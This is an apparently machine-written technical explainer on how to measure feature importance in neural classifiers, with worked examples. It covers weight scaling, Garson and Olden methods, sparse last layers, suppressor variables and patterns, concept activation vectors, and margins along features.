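The size of a weight can depend on scale even when no units of measurement, such as grams or kilograms, are involved. For a rectifier, max(0, 10t) = 10 · max(0, t), so multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias by 10 multiplies its activation by 10. In the small network from the beginning, the second unit would then compute max(0, 20x₂) instead of max(0, 2x₂). If its weight in the last layer is also changed from 4 to 0.4, the network gives the same output as before for every input, but the ranking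 of its hidden units by weight is reversed.

One remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its feature. In the four examples, the standard deviations are 1.22 and 4.30, so the products are 3.7 for feature 1 and 17.2 for feature 2. Rescaling feature 2 multiplies its standard deviation by 10 and divides its weight by 10, so the product stays the same. The product is the weight a feature would have if it were measured in units of its own standard deviation. Its absolute value also summarizes the feature's contributions, because it equals the root mean square of w_i(h_i − mean_i) over the data.

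| Measure | Features 1 and 2, before | Features 1 and 2, after |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 3 and 4 | 3 and 0.4 |
| Weight squared | 9 and 16 | 9 and 0.16 |
| Weight times standard deviation | 3.7 and 17.2 | 3.7 and 17.2 |
| Contribution from zero | 9 and 16 | 9 and 16 |
| Contribution from the average | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Contribution from the nearest boundary point | 7.2 and 12.8 | 19.7 and 0.3 |

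The contributions in the table are for h = (3, 4). Stretching an axis leaves these contributions unchanged if the reference point moves with the data, as zero and the average do. The nearest boundary point does not move with the data, because stretching one axis changes which point is nearest. So the measure of Zhuang and colleagues depends on how the axes are scaled, as w_i² does.

Shifting the zero point, as between Celsius and kelvin, affects other measures. If we add 1 to every value of feature 2 and lower the bias to −9 to compensate, the weights, standard deviations and distances do not change, but the contributions measured from zero become 9 and 20. Only the weight times the standard deviation and the contribution measured from the average stay the same under both changes.

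Rescaling a feature before training has a different effect from rescaling it afterwards. If the only training examples are (3, 4) and (0, 0), an SVM finds a weight vector proportional to (3, 4), because the hyperplane with the widest margin is perpendicular to the line between the two points. Multiplying feature 2 by 10 before training changes the points to (3, 40) and (0, 0), and the weight vector is then proportional to (3, 40), or (3, 400) in the original units. So multiplying feature 2 by 10 after training makes it look less important, but doing so before training makes the new classifier depend on it far more. When Guyon and colleagues standardised their genes, they made the weights comparable and also influenced which hyperplane the SVM would find.

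The product of weight and standard deviation has limits too. If features vary together, the variance of the score is not the sum of their separate parts. In the four examples, these parts are 13.5 and 296, while the variance of the score is 285.5. The difference of 24 comes from a slight negative correlation between the features and belongs to neither alone. The product also depends on the data used to measure the spread, so the ranking of features for the same classifier can change in another population.

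### Carrying a contribution back to the input

So far the features have been coordinates of the latent space. Zhuang and colleagues also wanted to know which inputs matter, which requires a way back from the boundary point to an input. Ordinary networks have no such way, because they discard information. Zhuang and colleagues therefore use invertible networks, whose blocks split the input in two and compute

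h₁ = x₂ + F(x₁), h₂ = x₁

F can be a small network and need not be invertible. Given h, we can compute x₁ = h₂ and then x₂ = h₁ − F(h₂). In a 110-layer network, photographs were recovered from the output of the last block with an error of about one millionth.

The method finds the nearest boundary point in latent space and maps it back to an input x_p. It then multiplies the difference x − x_p by the gradient of the score, which lists how fast the score changes with each input. For instance, let F(x₁) = x₁²/8. The input (4, 1) maps to the latent point (3, 4), and the boundary point (0.6, 0.8) maps back to the input (0.8, 0.52). The difference is (3.2, 0.48) and the gradient at x_p is (4.6, 3), so the importances are 14.7 and 1.4.

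These add up to 16.2, not to the score of 20, because the gradient changes along the way. The autism paper uses the gradient at x, which is (7, 3). That would give the same example contributions of 22.4 and 1.4, or 23.8 in total. The two versions agree for a linear classifier but can differ by any amount for a curved one, and neither paper explains why its version is preferable. The extension does remove one oddity, since the ranking of the inputs can now differ from example to example.

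Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 10 input dimensions, only 3 of them informative. Their network gave high importance to those three, and a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) picked out the same ones. The test is useful because the correct answer was known, but it is easy, since a method can tell useful inputs from useless ones and still rank the useful ones wrongly. Zhuang and colleagues also moved images of handwritten digits towards the boundary. An 8 lost its left half as it changed towards a 3, and a 7 gained a line at the bottom as it changed towards a 2.

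The autism paper applies the method to brain scans of 530 people with autism and 505 without. The inputs were the 19,900 correlations between pairs of brain regions, and the network classified 71% of the people correctly, compared with 70% for an earlier deep network. Zhuang and colleagues averaged each input's importance over the entire dataset and kept the top tenth. A linear model predicted a score for social difficulties slightly better from these inputs than from all of them, with a correlation of 0.18 instead of 0.14. This gain may be overstated, because the data used to choose the inputs probably included the people on whom they tested the predictions.

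### Earlier attempts to read the weights

Multiplying weights by activations goes back at least to 1989, when Sanger proposed the contribution analysis that Shultz and Elman describe in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*. Sanger multiplied a hidden unit's activation by its output weight and by the sign of the correct answer. The result is positive if the unit pushes the output in the right direction. In the running example, feature 1 pushes the negative point (1, 0) towards the wrong class, so its contribution is −3. Sanger argued that neither a large weight nor a large activation has much effect if the other is small.

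Sanger measured contributions relative to zero, which he did not need to name as the reference. He used them to look for groups of hidden units that work together in a small version of NETtalk, a network that turns written English into speech. Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks with connections that skip layers. On the problem of telling apart two interlocking spirals, they found that multiplying by the correct answer obscured how the network worked, and they suggested omitting that step.

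Garson's method (1991) ranks the inputs of a network with one hidden layer using only its weights. The weight from input i to hidden unit j is u_ij, and the weight from that unit to the output is v_j. The form used in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* divides each |v_j| among the inputs in proportion to |u_ij|, and an input's importance is the sum of its shares over all hidden units.

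Garson's method can misjudge importance because its absolute values hide cancellation. For example, if two hidden units compute 3x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂, with output weights 1 and −1 and no nonlinear function, the output is (3x₁ + x₂) − (3x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Here x₁ has no effect, but Garson's method gives it 75% of the importance. Olden's alternative keeps the signs and adds up the products u_ij · v_j, which correctly gives 3 − 3 = 0 for x₁ and 1 + 1 = 2 for x₂.

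Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, compared the methods on simulated data, where they knew the true order of importance. The similarity between the true and estimated rankings averaged 0.92 for the signed sum and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's method, which they noted was the one ecologists used most, ranked last.

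But the signed sum is exact only if the hidden units are linear. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* describes that case, in which one can read the contributions from the model's coefficients. With rectifiers in the example, the output is max(0, 3x₁ + x₂) − max(0, 3x₁ − x₂). If x₂ is 1, the output rises from 0 to 2 as x₁ goes from −1 to 1, so x₁ matters even though its signed sum is zero. The good result of Olden and colleagues therefore holds for the kinds of relationship they simulated, but may not hold for a network whose hidden units switch on and off. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights*, the manual page for a common implementation, also advises against comparing the values between models.

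Applied papers have continued to use Garson's method since the comparison, for example to rank influences on residents' happiness or the signals of a chemical sensor for nitrophenols. The formula varies between papers. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* divides |u_ij · v_j| by the sum of the same products over all inputs to unit j. Since |v_j| is in both the numerator and the denominator, it cancels. The ranking therefore ignores the output weights, and a hidden unit with almost no influence on the output counts as much as any other.

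### Last layers with few weights

Even where the weights are a fair measure of importance, there may be too many to read. The last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so it has about two million weights. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) leave the rest of the network unchanged and train a new last layer in which most weights are exactly zero. They standardise the features first, which solves the scaling problem.

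They get the zeros by adding a penalty on the weights to the training error:

λ · [(1 − α) · ½||w||² + α · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)]

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The absolute-value part removes features by reducing their weights to zero, while the squared part shrinks all the weights in proportion and never removes any. Suppose the features are standardised and uncorrelated, the error is squared, and two features would have weights of 0.8 and 0.1 without a penalty. With α = 1 and λ = 0.2, only the absolute values are penalised, and each weight moves 0.2 towards zero, stopping if it reaches zero, which leaves 0.6 and 0. With α = 0 and the same λ, only the squares are penalised, and each weight is divided by 1.2, which leaves 0.67 and 0.08.

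The penalty also helps give the weight for a single class a fixed meaning. In the earlier classifier for cats, dogs and foxes, the weights of feature 1 were 4, 1 and −8. Subtracting 1 from all three changes no decision but lowers the sum of their absolute values from 13 to 12, the smallest sum any such shift can give, so the penalty favours 3, 0 and −9. A weight of 0 then means that the feature counts for that class as it does for the class with the middle weight.

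Wong and colleagues found that about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate ImageNet classifier. They then tested whether the features with the largest weights really do the work, by letting each classifier use only those features, or only the others. The table gives accuracies for ImageNet, with the top 10 features, and for a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with the top 5:

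| Last layer | All features | Only the top features | Only the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Film reviews, ordinary | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Film reviews, sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

The ordinary film-review classifier is the clearest case against judging a feature's importance by its weight. On their own, the five features with the largest weights do little better than guessing, which would be right about 50% of the time, and removing them hardly lowers the classifier's accuracy. One of the top three responded mainly to negative words, although the classifier used it as evidence for a positive review. In the sparse version, the top five features are both sufficient and necessary.

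People also understood the sparse layers better. Wong and colleagues showed paid volunteers pictures of five features that a classifier used for an unnamed class, along with the features' weights, and asked which of three photographs would get the highest probability for that class. The volunteers were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the ordinary one, compared with 33% for guessing. Part of the difference may be that five features are a quarter of those a sparse layer uses for a class, but a tiny fraction of those an ordinary layer uses.

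Like a probe, however, a sparse layer may not find the network's own hyperplanes, particularly if several features carry much the same information, so findings about it need to be checked on the original network. Wong and colleagues did this for a model that flags toxic comments, which its developers had trained not to treat mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer's features suggested that the model now treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments changed the verdict to harmless in 74% of cases with the sparse layer and 62% with the original one. The original model therefore had the same fault, which was hard to see from its weights.

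## Features that carry the signal and features that cancel noise

Guyon and colleagues noted in their work on genes that some features get a large weight only because they cancel noise in other features. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It has no statistical link with the class, but a classifier that can use it makes fewer errors.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure varies with age in everyone, so the same reading can be worrying in a young patient and normal in an old one. A classifier can correct for this by subtracting the part of the reading that age explains, which gives age a negative weight even though age alone does not help predict who has the disease.

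### The standard example

The simplest case has two features:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

Here s is the signal, which is 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, and d is noise that has nothing to do with the class. If d is either 2 or −2, there are four equally common cases:

| Class | d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Positive | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
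| Negative | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Negative | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The values of x₂ are the same in both classes, so a classifier that uses only x₂ can do no better than chance. One that uses only x₁ gets at most three of the four cases right, for example by labeling everything above 2 positive. But the weights (1, −1) recover s exactly and classify all four correctly. Ranking by absolute weight would make the two features equally important, although x₂ on its own contains no information about s.

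### From the weight vector to the pattern

A 2014 paper on brain imaging by Haufe, Meinecke and others proposed converting the weights into a pattern, which describes how the features shift when the signal changes. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, restate the method. To derive it, take features with an average of zero, let ŝ = w·x be the score, and write the features as

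x = a·ŝ + ε

where a is the pattern and ε is whatever part of the features does not vary with the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes ε and leaves Cov(x, ŝ) = a·Var(ŝ). Since ŝ = w·x, the left side equals Σ_x w, where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the features. This gives

a = Σ_x w / Var(w·x)

Each entry of a is the slope of the line that best predicts one feature from the score.

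In the example, s has variance 1 and d has variance 4, so x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. With w = (1, −1), Σ_x w is (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The variance of the score is 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0), and the entry for the suppressor variable, x₂, is zero.

The suppressor's entry is zero only if the classifier cancels the noise completely. If a penalty on large weights leaves the classifier with w = (1, −½), the score is s + d/2, which has variance 2, and the pattern is (3/2, 2/2) = (1.5, 1). The suppressor's entry is now 1 because the score still contains some of d. Replacing the score with the true class in the formula would give (1, 0) for any weights, but the result would then describe only the data. Gjølbye and colleagues keep the classifier's output for this reason.

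### Which methods give the suppressor importance

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular methods do with a slightly more general problem. (XAI stands for "explainable artificial intelligence".) The class again shifts only x₁, by 1 or −1. Both features contain normally distributed noise, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c. The weights of the best possible classifier are proportional to

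(1, −c·σ₁/σ₂)

so x₂ gets a non-zero weight whenever the noise is correlated. It can even get the larger one. With c = −0.8, σ₁² = 1 and σ₂² = 0.15, and the weight vector scaled to length one, the weights are 0.44 and 0.90. The best classifier with x₁ alone is right 84% of the time in this case, and the one with both features 95%.

The methods fall into two groups:

| Method | What it measures | Importance of x₂ |
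|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the score per unit of the feature, which here is the weight | Not zero |
| LIME | Weight in a linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs around one example | Not zero |
| Integrated gradients | Contribution from a chosen reference point | Not zero |
| SHAP, with features treated as independent | Contribution from the average | Not zero |
| Partial dependence plot | Average score when one sets the feature to a value in all examples | Not zero |
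| Counterfactual | Change in the feature on the way to the nearest boundary point | Not zero |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in error when the feature's weight becomes zero | Not zero |
| Permutation importance | Rise in error when one shuffles the feature's values | Not zero |
| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the score | Zero |
| M-plot | Average score among the examples that have a given value | Zero |
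| FIRM | Spread of the averages in an M-plot | Zero |
| PatternAttribution | Weight times pattern | Zero |

Comparing the partial dependence plot with the M-plot shows most clearly how the groups differ. In the example with weights 0.44 and 0.90, a partial dependence plot at x₂ = 0.5 sets x₂ to that value in every data point and leaves x₁ unchanged, which adds 0.90 · 0.5 = 0.45 to the average score. An M-plot averages only over data points where x₂ is already 0.5. Because the noise is correlated, x₁ averages −1.03 in those data points, which contributes 0.44 · (−1.03) = −0.45 and cancels the effect of x₂.

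Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all orders of revealing the features, can fall into either group. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations still gives x₂ some importance. Revealing x₂ first doesn't change the expected score, but revealing it after x₁ does, because x₂ indicates how much of x₁ is noise. The average of the two effects is therefore nonzero for most examples.

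Another method divides R², the share of the variation in the class that a linear model explains, among the features. If a new model is trained for each set of features, x₂ gets a share because adding it to x₁ raises R² from 0.50 to 0.74 in the example. Wilming and colleagues also tried a version that trains only one model and scores each feature by its weight times its correlation with the class. In this version x₂ gets zero because it is uncorrelated with the class.

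Looking only at the top of a ranking does not reliably exclude suppressors. Permutation puts x₁ first, with a rise in squared error of 1.11 against 0.24 for x₂, but a ranking by weight puts x₂ first by a factor of two. Wilming and colleagues concede that suppressors in real data are rarely completely unrelated to the class. If x₂ carried a little signal, its correct importance would no longer be zero, and nobody has established what it should be instead. Their problem shows that these methods can highlight a feature with no link to the class, but not how often this happens in practice.

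### The case for requiring a link with the class

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues turn the observation into a requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance to a feature only when that feature, on its own, has a statistical link with the class. They argue that most uses of importance scores take the property for granted:

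- A doctor who checks a diagnosis expects the highlighted features to be signs of the disease.
- A scientist who looks for new associations expects the highlighted features to be associated with something.
- A bank customer who follows advice to change a highlighted feature expects to become a better risk, and not only to get a better score.

A suppressor variable meets none of these three expectations. Haufe and colleagues add that the usual test of an explanation, removing the highlighted features and checking whether accuracy drops, can't detect the problem. Removing x₂ lowers accuracy, so a method that highlights x₂ passes. The problem also occurs in simple models, since the standard example is a linear model with two weights.

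Their hiring example shows how a weight can mislead. Suppose a model predicts job performance and gives weight to an applicant's sex. The model may treat one sex as better at the job, or it may use sex to remove a bias from another feature, such as a test on which one group scores higher for reasons unrelated to the job. If the test result is s + d, where d is the group's advantage, and the feature for sex equals d, the weights (1, −1) produce the score s, which does not depend on sex. If an auditor forced the weight on sex to zero, the score would include the bias again.

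Stefan Haufe is an author of all four papers discussed so far, from 2014, 2023, 2025 and 2026, so their agreement is not independent support. The algebra is easy to check, but the step from the algebra to the requirement is more doubtful.

### The classifier does use the suppressor

One objection is that x₂ matters to the hyperplane. In the standard example, the boundary is the line x₁ = x₂, which slopes only because x₂ has a nonzero weight. If someone set that weight to zero because x₂'s pattern is zero, and left everything else unchanged, the classifier would get two of the four cases right instead of all four. Haufe and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer needs this information to remove unused features.

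The pattern also errs in the other direction, by giving full marks to a feature that the classifier ignores. If x₁ is the clean signal and x₂ a noisy copy of it, the best classifier needs only x₁, but both features rise and fall with the score:

| Features | Weights | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| x₁ = s, x₂ = s + d | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| x₁ = s + d, x₂ = s − d | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |

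The weights and the pattern agree about relative importance only in the last row, where the features carry the signal equally well.

Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "changing a feature". If somebody edits x₂ in the classifier's input and leaves x₁ as it is, the score changes in proportion to x₂'s weight. If d changes in the world, x₁ and x₂ change together and the score stays the same. Only the weight measures how much a feature matters to the separation, so it is the right measure for questions about the hyperplane, such as which features one can delete. The pattern is the right measure for questions about what the score is associated with in the data. Readers told that a feature is "important", however, will usually think it is linked to the class.

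The statistical association property is too strict as a general definition of importance because it considers features one at a time. In XOR, neither input alone predicts the class, so any method that gives importance to either input violates the property, even though both inputs carry the signal. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers features individually and leave interactions to future work.

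### Suppressors in non-linear classifiers

The formula for the pattern needs a weight vector, which a non-linear classifier does not have in input space. PatternLocal, a method by Gjølbye and colleagues, therefore builds a separate pattern for each example. It first fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs around the example, for instance with LIME. It then computes how each feature varies with the linear model's output across real training examples, counting those near the example more heavily.

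A version of XOR with three features illustrates PatternLocal. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class is the sign of s₁s₂. The product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂, so its sign always gives the class. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), which gives the suppressor x₃ a nonzero weight unless s₁ = s₂. At a point with s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the weights are (1, 3, 2), and PatternLocal turns them into a vector proportional to (1, 3, 0).

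Gjølbye and colleagues claim that this zero holds for any way of favouring nearby examples that depends only on distance, but their derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which change when nearby examples are favoured. Suppose all three sources have variance 1 and the importance of training examples falls off with distance as a normal curve with standard deviation 1. The result is then proportional to (1, 2, 0.5), so the suppressor drops from two thirds of the largest entry to a quarter, but not to zero. With a very narrow curve, PatternLocal would return the original weights, so protecting against suppressors requires giving up some focus on the individual example. The example also fits poorly with the statistical association property, since x₁ and x₂, like the suppressor, have no link with the class on their own.

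Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on two collections of artificial images in which they knew the relevant pixels. One consists of 40,000 pictures of shapes made from four squares, hidden in noise. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels correlated, which turns some background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal matched the true pixels better than the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, or when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes in smoothed noise, simple filters that only detect edges did as well or better. When the researchers gradually raised the proportion of smoothed noise in a further test, the other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed about the same, which is good evidence that it works for the intended reason.

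PatternLocal did much worse on brain scans with artificial lesions. The main measure is how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the longest possible distance. PatternLocal scored 0.166, second worst of nine methods, while integrated gradients scored 0.101. PatternLocal came first, at 0.102, only when Gjølbye and colleagues counted just the regions with an importance above 0.9. Even then, 83% of its importance lay outside the lesions on average, compared with 54% for integrated gradients (whose results varied widely between images). The paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods does not hold here. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the methods against the known answers, which are unavailable in real applications, and PatternLocal had four settings to tune while several other methods had none.

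### Concept activation vectors

The same problem arises when a researcher looks for a feature's direction in latent space. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector in 2018. To find one, a researcher collects examples with and without some concept, such as a plaster next to a mole in photographs of skin, and fits a probe that separates the two groups in one layer's latent space. The concept activation vector v is the probe's weight vector.

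Its main use is to test whether the network's decision depends on the concept. Let g be the score of a class as a function of the activations h. The sensitivity of an example is the rate at which g changes along v:

sensitivity(h) = ∇g(h) · v

The TCAV score ("testing with concept activation vectors") is the fraction of examples with a positive sensitivity. In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues compute it over the examples that contain the concept. A TCAV score near 1 means the concept raises the class score, a score near 0 means the concept lowers it, and a score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. In the last latent space, the gradient is the network's weight vector w at every point, so every example has the same sensitivity, w·v, and the TCAV score depends only on the sign of w·v.

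That sign can be wrong if v comes from a probe. Pahde and colleagues construct a case in which the network has w = (1, −1) and the concept moves activations along (1, 1). The concept has no effect on the score, because (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0. Rotating the noise direction changes the sensitivity measured with a probe's weights, even though the network and the concept stay the same.

In a simpler version, the two coordinates have independent noise, and the best probe divides the concept's shift in each coordinate by the variance of the noise there. With variances of 1 and 4, the probe's weights are proportional to (1, ¼), the sensitivity is ¾, and the TCAV score is 1. With variances of 4 and 1, the weights are proportional to (¼, 1), the sensitivity is −¾, and the TCAV score is 0, so changing only the noise makes the concept seem to count against the class instead of for it.

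Pahde and colleagues propose setting v to a pattern instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, their pattern is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, the pattern is (1, 1) for both kinds of noise, which gives the correct sensitivity of zero.

They compared the two kinds of vector in three image networks (VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0), using concepts they had planted in the data. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a set of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group. They also generated cartoon birds of ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. They found the true direction of a concept by subtracting the activations for an image without the concept from those for the same image with it.

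In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and for all three collections, the pattern was closer to this true direction, while the probe's weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. When the activations were rescaled first, the weights moved closer to the true direction, but the pattern was still closer. The comparison somewhat favours the pattern, because the "true direction" is also a difference in activations. The results show that the pattern and the weights have different directions in real networks, but which one to call the concept's direction depends on its intended use.

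To classify the birds, a network has to use the part that defines a class, so that part's TCAV scores should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible with patterns but not with probe weights. In ResNet18, they were as far as possible with both. This test measures only the distance from 0.5, so a vector that pointed the wrong way for every image would also pass.

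The strongest results come from removing the planted shortcuts. Pahde and colleagues trained each network a little further, with a penalty on the squared sensitivity to the unwanted concept, and then tested it on images that all contained the timestamp or the extra brightness:

| Network and shortcut | Uncorrected | Best of four probes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 28% | 37% | 69% |
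| VGG16, brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| ResNet18, brightness | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% |

The pattern performed best in five of the six cases, by a wide margin for the timestamp in VGG16. But it sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images, from 84% to 76% for ResNet18 with the timestamp and from 79% to 74% for EfficientNet-B0 with the brightness. The choice of vector made little difference to accuracy for plasters, which actually occur in the skin photographs.

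### The normal and the translation

The claim that a network represents a yes-or-no feature "linearly" can mean two things. One is that a hyperplane separates the points that have the feature from those that lack it, in which case the relevant direction is the hyperplane's normal, also called its weight vector. The other is that switching the feature on moves every point by the same vector, called the translation.

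A feature can move every point by the same vector even when no hyperplane separates the points with the feature from those without it. For example, suppose the points without the feature are 0 and 2 on a number line, and switching it on moves them to 1 and 3. Both points move by 1, but no single threshold separates 0 and 2 from 1 and 3. A hyperplane can also separate the two groups when the points move by different vectors. If the feature moves (0, 0) to (1, 3) and (0, 5) to (1, −7), the line h₁ = ½ separates the groups perfectly, although the points move by (1, 3) and (1, −12).

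When both are true and the normal n points towards the side with the feature, it follows only that n·v is positive, where v is the translation. Every move along v must cross the hyperplane, but it can cross at any angle that isn't parallel. In the standard example, the normal is (1, −1) and the translation runs along (1, 0), so they are 45 degrees apart. In Wilming and colleagues' example with weights of 0.44 and 0.90, the angle between them is 64 degrees.

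The normal is the better choice for detection. In the standard example, reading the signal along the normal, (1, −1), classifies all four cases correctly, while reading it along (1, 0) classifies only three. Pahde and colleagues also recommend weight vectors for detection, for instance in models that describe an input by a list of concepts and then classify it from that list.

Intervention usually calls for the translation. In the negative case (1, 2), the noise d is 2. Adding (2, 0) gives the positive case with the same noise, (3, 2). Adding (1, −1), a step along the normal, gives (2, 1), which has the same score of 1. But this step also changes the noise, lowering x₂ from 2 to 1, so any other part of the network that reads x₂ will receive a value that never occurs in the data. The normal is still the direction that crosses this one boundary with the smallest possible change. Whether such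 interventions work in language models is discussed later.

A pattern is a good estimate of the translation only if the groups with and without the feature are otherwise alike. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) shows how this condition fails in photographs of celebrities, where beards and neckties often occur together. Suppose a network has one coordinate for neckties and one for beards, each 0 or 1, and that 80% of the people with a necktie have a beard, compared with 20% of those without. The pattern for "necktie" is then (1, 0.6), so adding it to the network's representation of a face also raises the beard coordinate by 0.6. A probe for neckties could use the weights (1, 0), which here are also the correct translation.

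Erogullari and colleagues start from patterns and penalize pairs of concept vectors that are not at right angles. On the celebrity photographs, and on cartoon birds for which they had paired certain beaks and tails in 70% of cases, the vectors ended up almost exactly at right angles and still separated the concepts about as well as before. Good separation shows that a vector works as a normal, but it doesn't show that the vector is the true translation, and the true translations need not be at right angles. In the standard example, the signal moves the features along (1, 0) and the noise moves them along (1, 1), so forcing the two vectors to be at right angles would make at least one of them wrong.

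## Importance as distance to the boundary along a feature

A feature's importance can also be measured by how far an example would have to move along that feature alone before its predicted class changes. The shorter the distance, the more important the feature. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines this distance for any set of directions. The margin of an example x in a subspace S is the length of the shortest change δ in S that gives x + δ a different predicted class. This is the ordinary margin if S contains every direction, and the distance along one feature if S is a single direction.

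For a linear classifier, moving t units along a direction u of length one changes the score by t(w·u), so the score reaches zero at a distance of

margin along u = |score| / |w·u|

With w = (3, 4), the example (3, 4) has a score of 20. Its margin is 20/3 ≈ 6.67 along feature 1 and 20/4 = 5 along feature 2. The ratio between these distances is the same for every example, so the ranking never changes. If d is the ordinary margin and d_i the margin along feature i, then d²/d_i² = w_i²/||w||², which gives 36% for feature 1 and 64% for feature 2. These are the same shares that the squared weights gave earlier, so for a flat boundary the distances add no information about importance beyond the weights. Like the weights, the distances depend on units, so multiplying feature 2 by 10 changes its distance from 5 to 50.

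For a subspace S with several directions, the length of w's projection onto S, ||P_S w||, replaces |w·u|, so the margin is |score| / ||P_S w||.

### When the boundary bends

The distances become informative when the boundary is curved, as it usually is in input space. Most research therefore measures them there and treats features as directions in that space.

The small network from the beginning has the score 3·max(0, x₁ + x₂) + 4·max(0, 2x₂) − 5. Both hidden units are active at the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 0.5), so the score has the same gradient at both:

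| | Input (1, 2) | Input (3, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the score | (3, 11) | (3, 11) |
| Distance to the boundary along x₁ | No crossing | 3.17 |
| Distance to the boundary along x₂ | 1.82 | 1.83 |

Lowering x₁ from (1, 2) switches off the first hidden unit, but the second still contributes 16, so the score never falls below 11 and the class stays the same. Lowering x₁ from (3, 0.5) does change the class. The gradient can't show this difference because it only describes how the score changes near each input.

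### How to estimate the distance

In a real network nobody can solve for the crossing directly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use *DeepFool*, restricted to the chosen subspace. For two classes, it works like this:

1. Compute the score and its gradient g at the current point.
2. Keep only P_S g, the part of the gradient that lies in S.
3. Pretend that the score is linear and take the step that would bring it to zero, −(score/||P_S g||²) · P_S g.
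4. Stop if the class has changed. Otherwise, repeat from the new point.

Starting from (3, 0.5) and moving only along x₂, the score is 9.5 and the slope is 11, so the first step lowers x₂ by 0.86, to −0.36. The second hidden unit is now off, the score is 2.91 and the slope is 3. The next step lowers x₂ by another 0.97, to −1.33, which is on the boundary. (In practice one goes slightly past it, and a binary search can then locate the crossing more precisely.)

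The crossing that *DeepFool* finds may not be the nearest, so its distance is an upper bound on the true margin. The method can also fail to find a crossing along a single feature. For example, if the score is 1 − x₂ − x₁²/4, the slope along x₁ is zero at (0, 0), so the method can't take a first step along x₁, even though the class changes at x₁ = ±2.

Modas (2022) explains in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that the group chose this method because attacks that search within a fixed distance of the input don't look for the smallest change, while more elaborate searches take longer, are harder to tune and usually find nearly the same boundary crossings.

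### One informative direction in a hundred

To see whether short distances pick out informative features, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues first built data for which they knew the answer. Each of 10,000 points had 100 coordinates. One coordinate gave the class and the other 99 were random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A random rotation then mixed the coordinates, so that the informative direction, u₁, did not line up with any single input. They trained a network with ten hidden layers, which classified all test points correctly, and a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. These are the median margins:

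| Directions searched | Network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The informative direction u₁ | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 directions at right angles to u₁ | 12.36 | 38.3 |
| A 3-dimensional subspace at right angles to u₁ | 102.0 | 193.0 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace | 27.90 | 12.08 |

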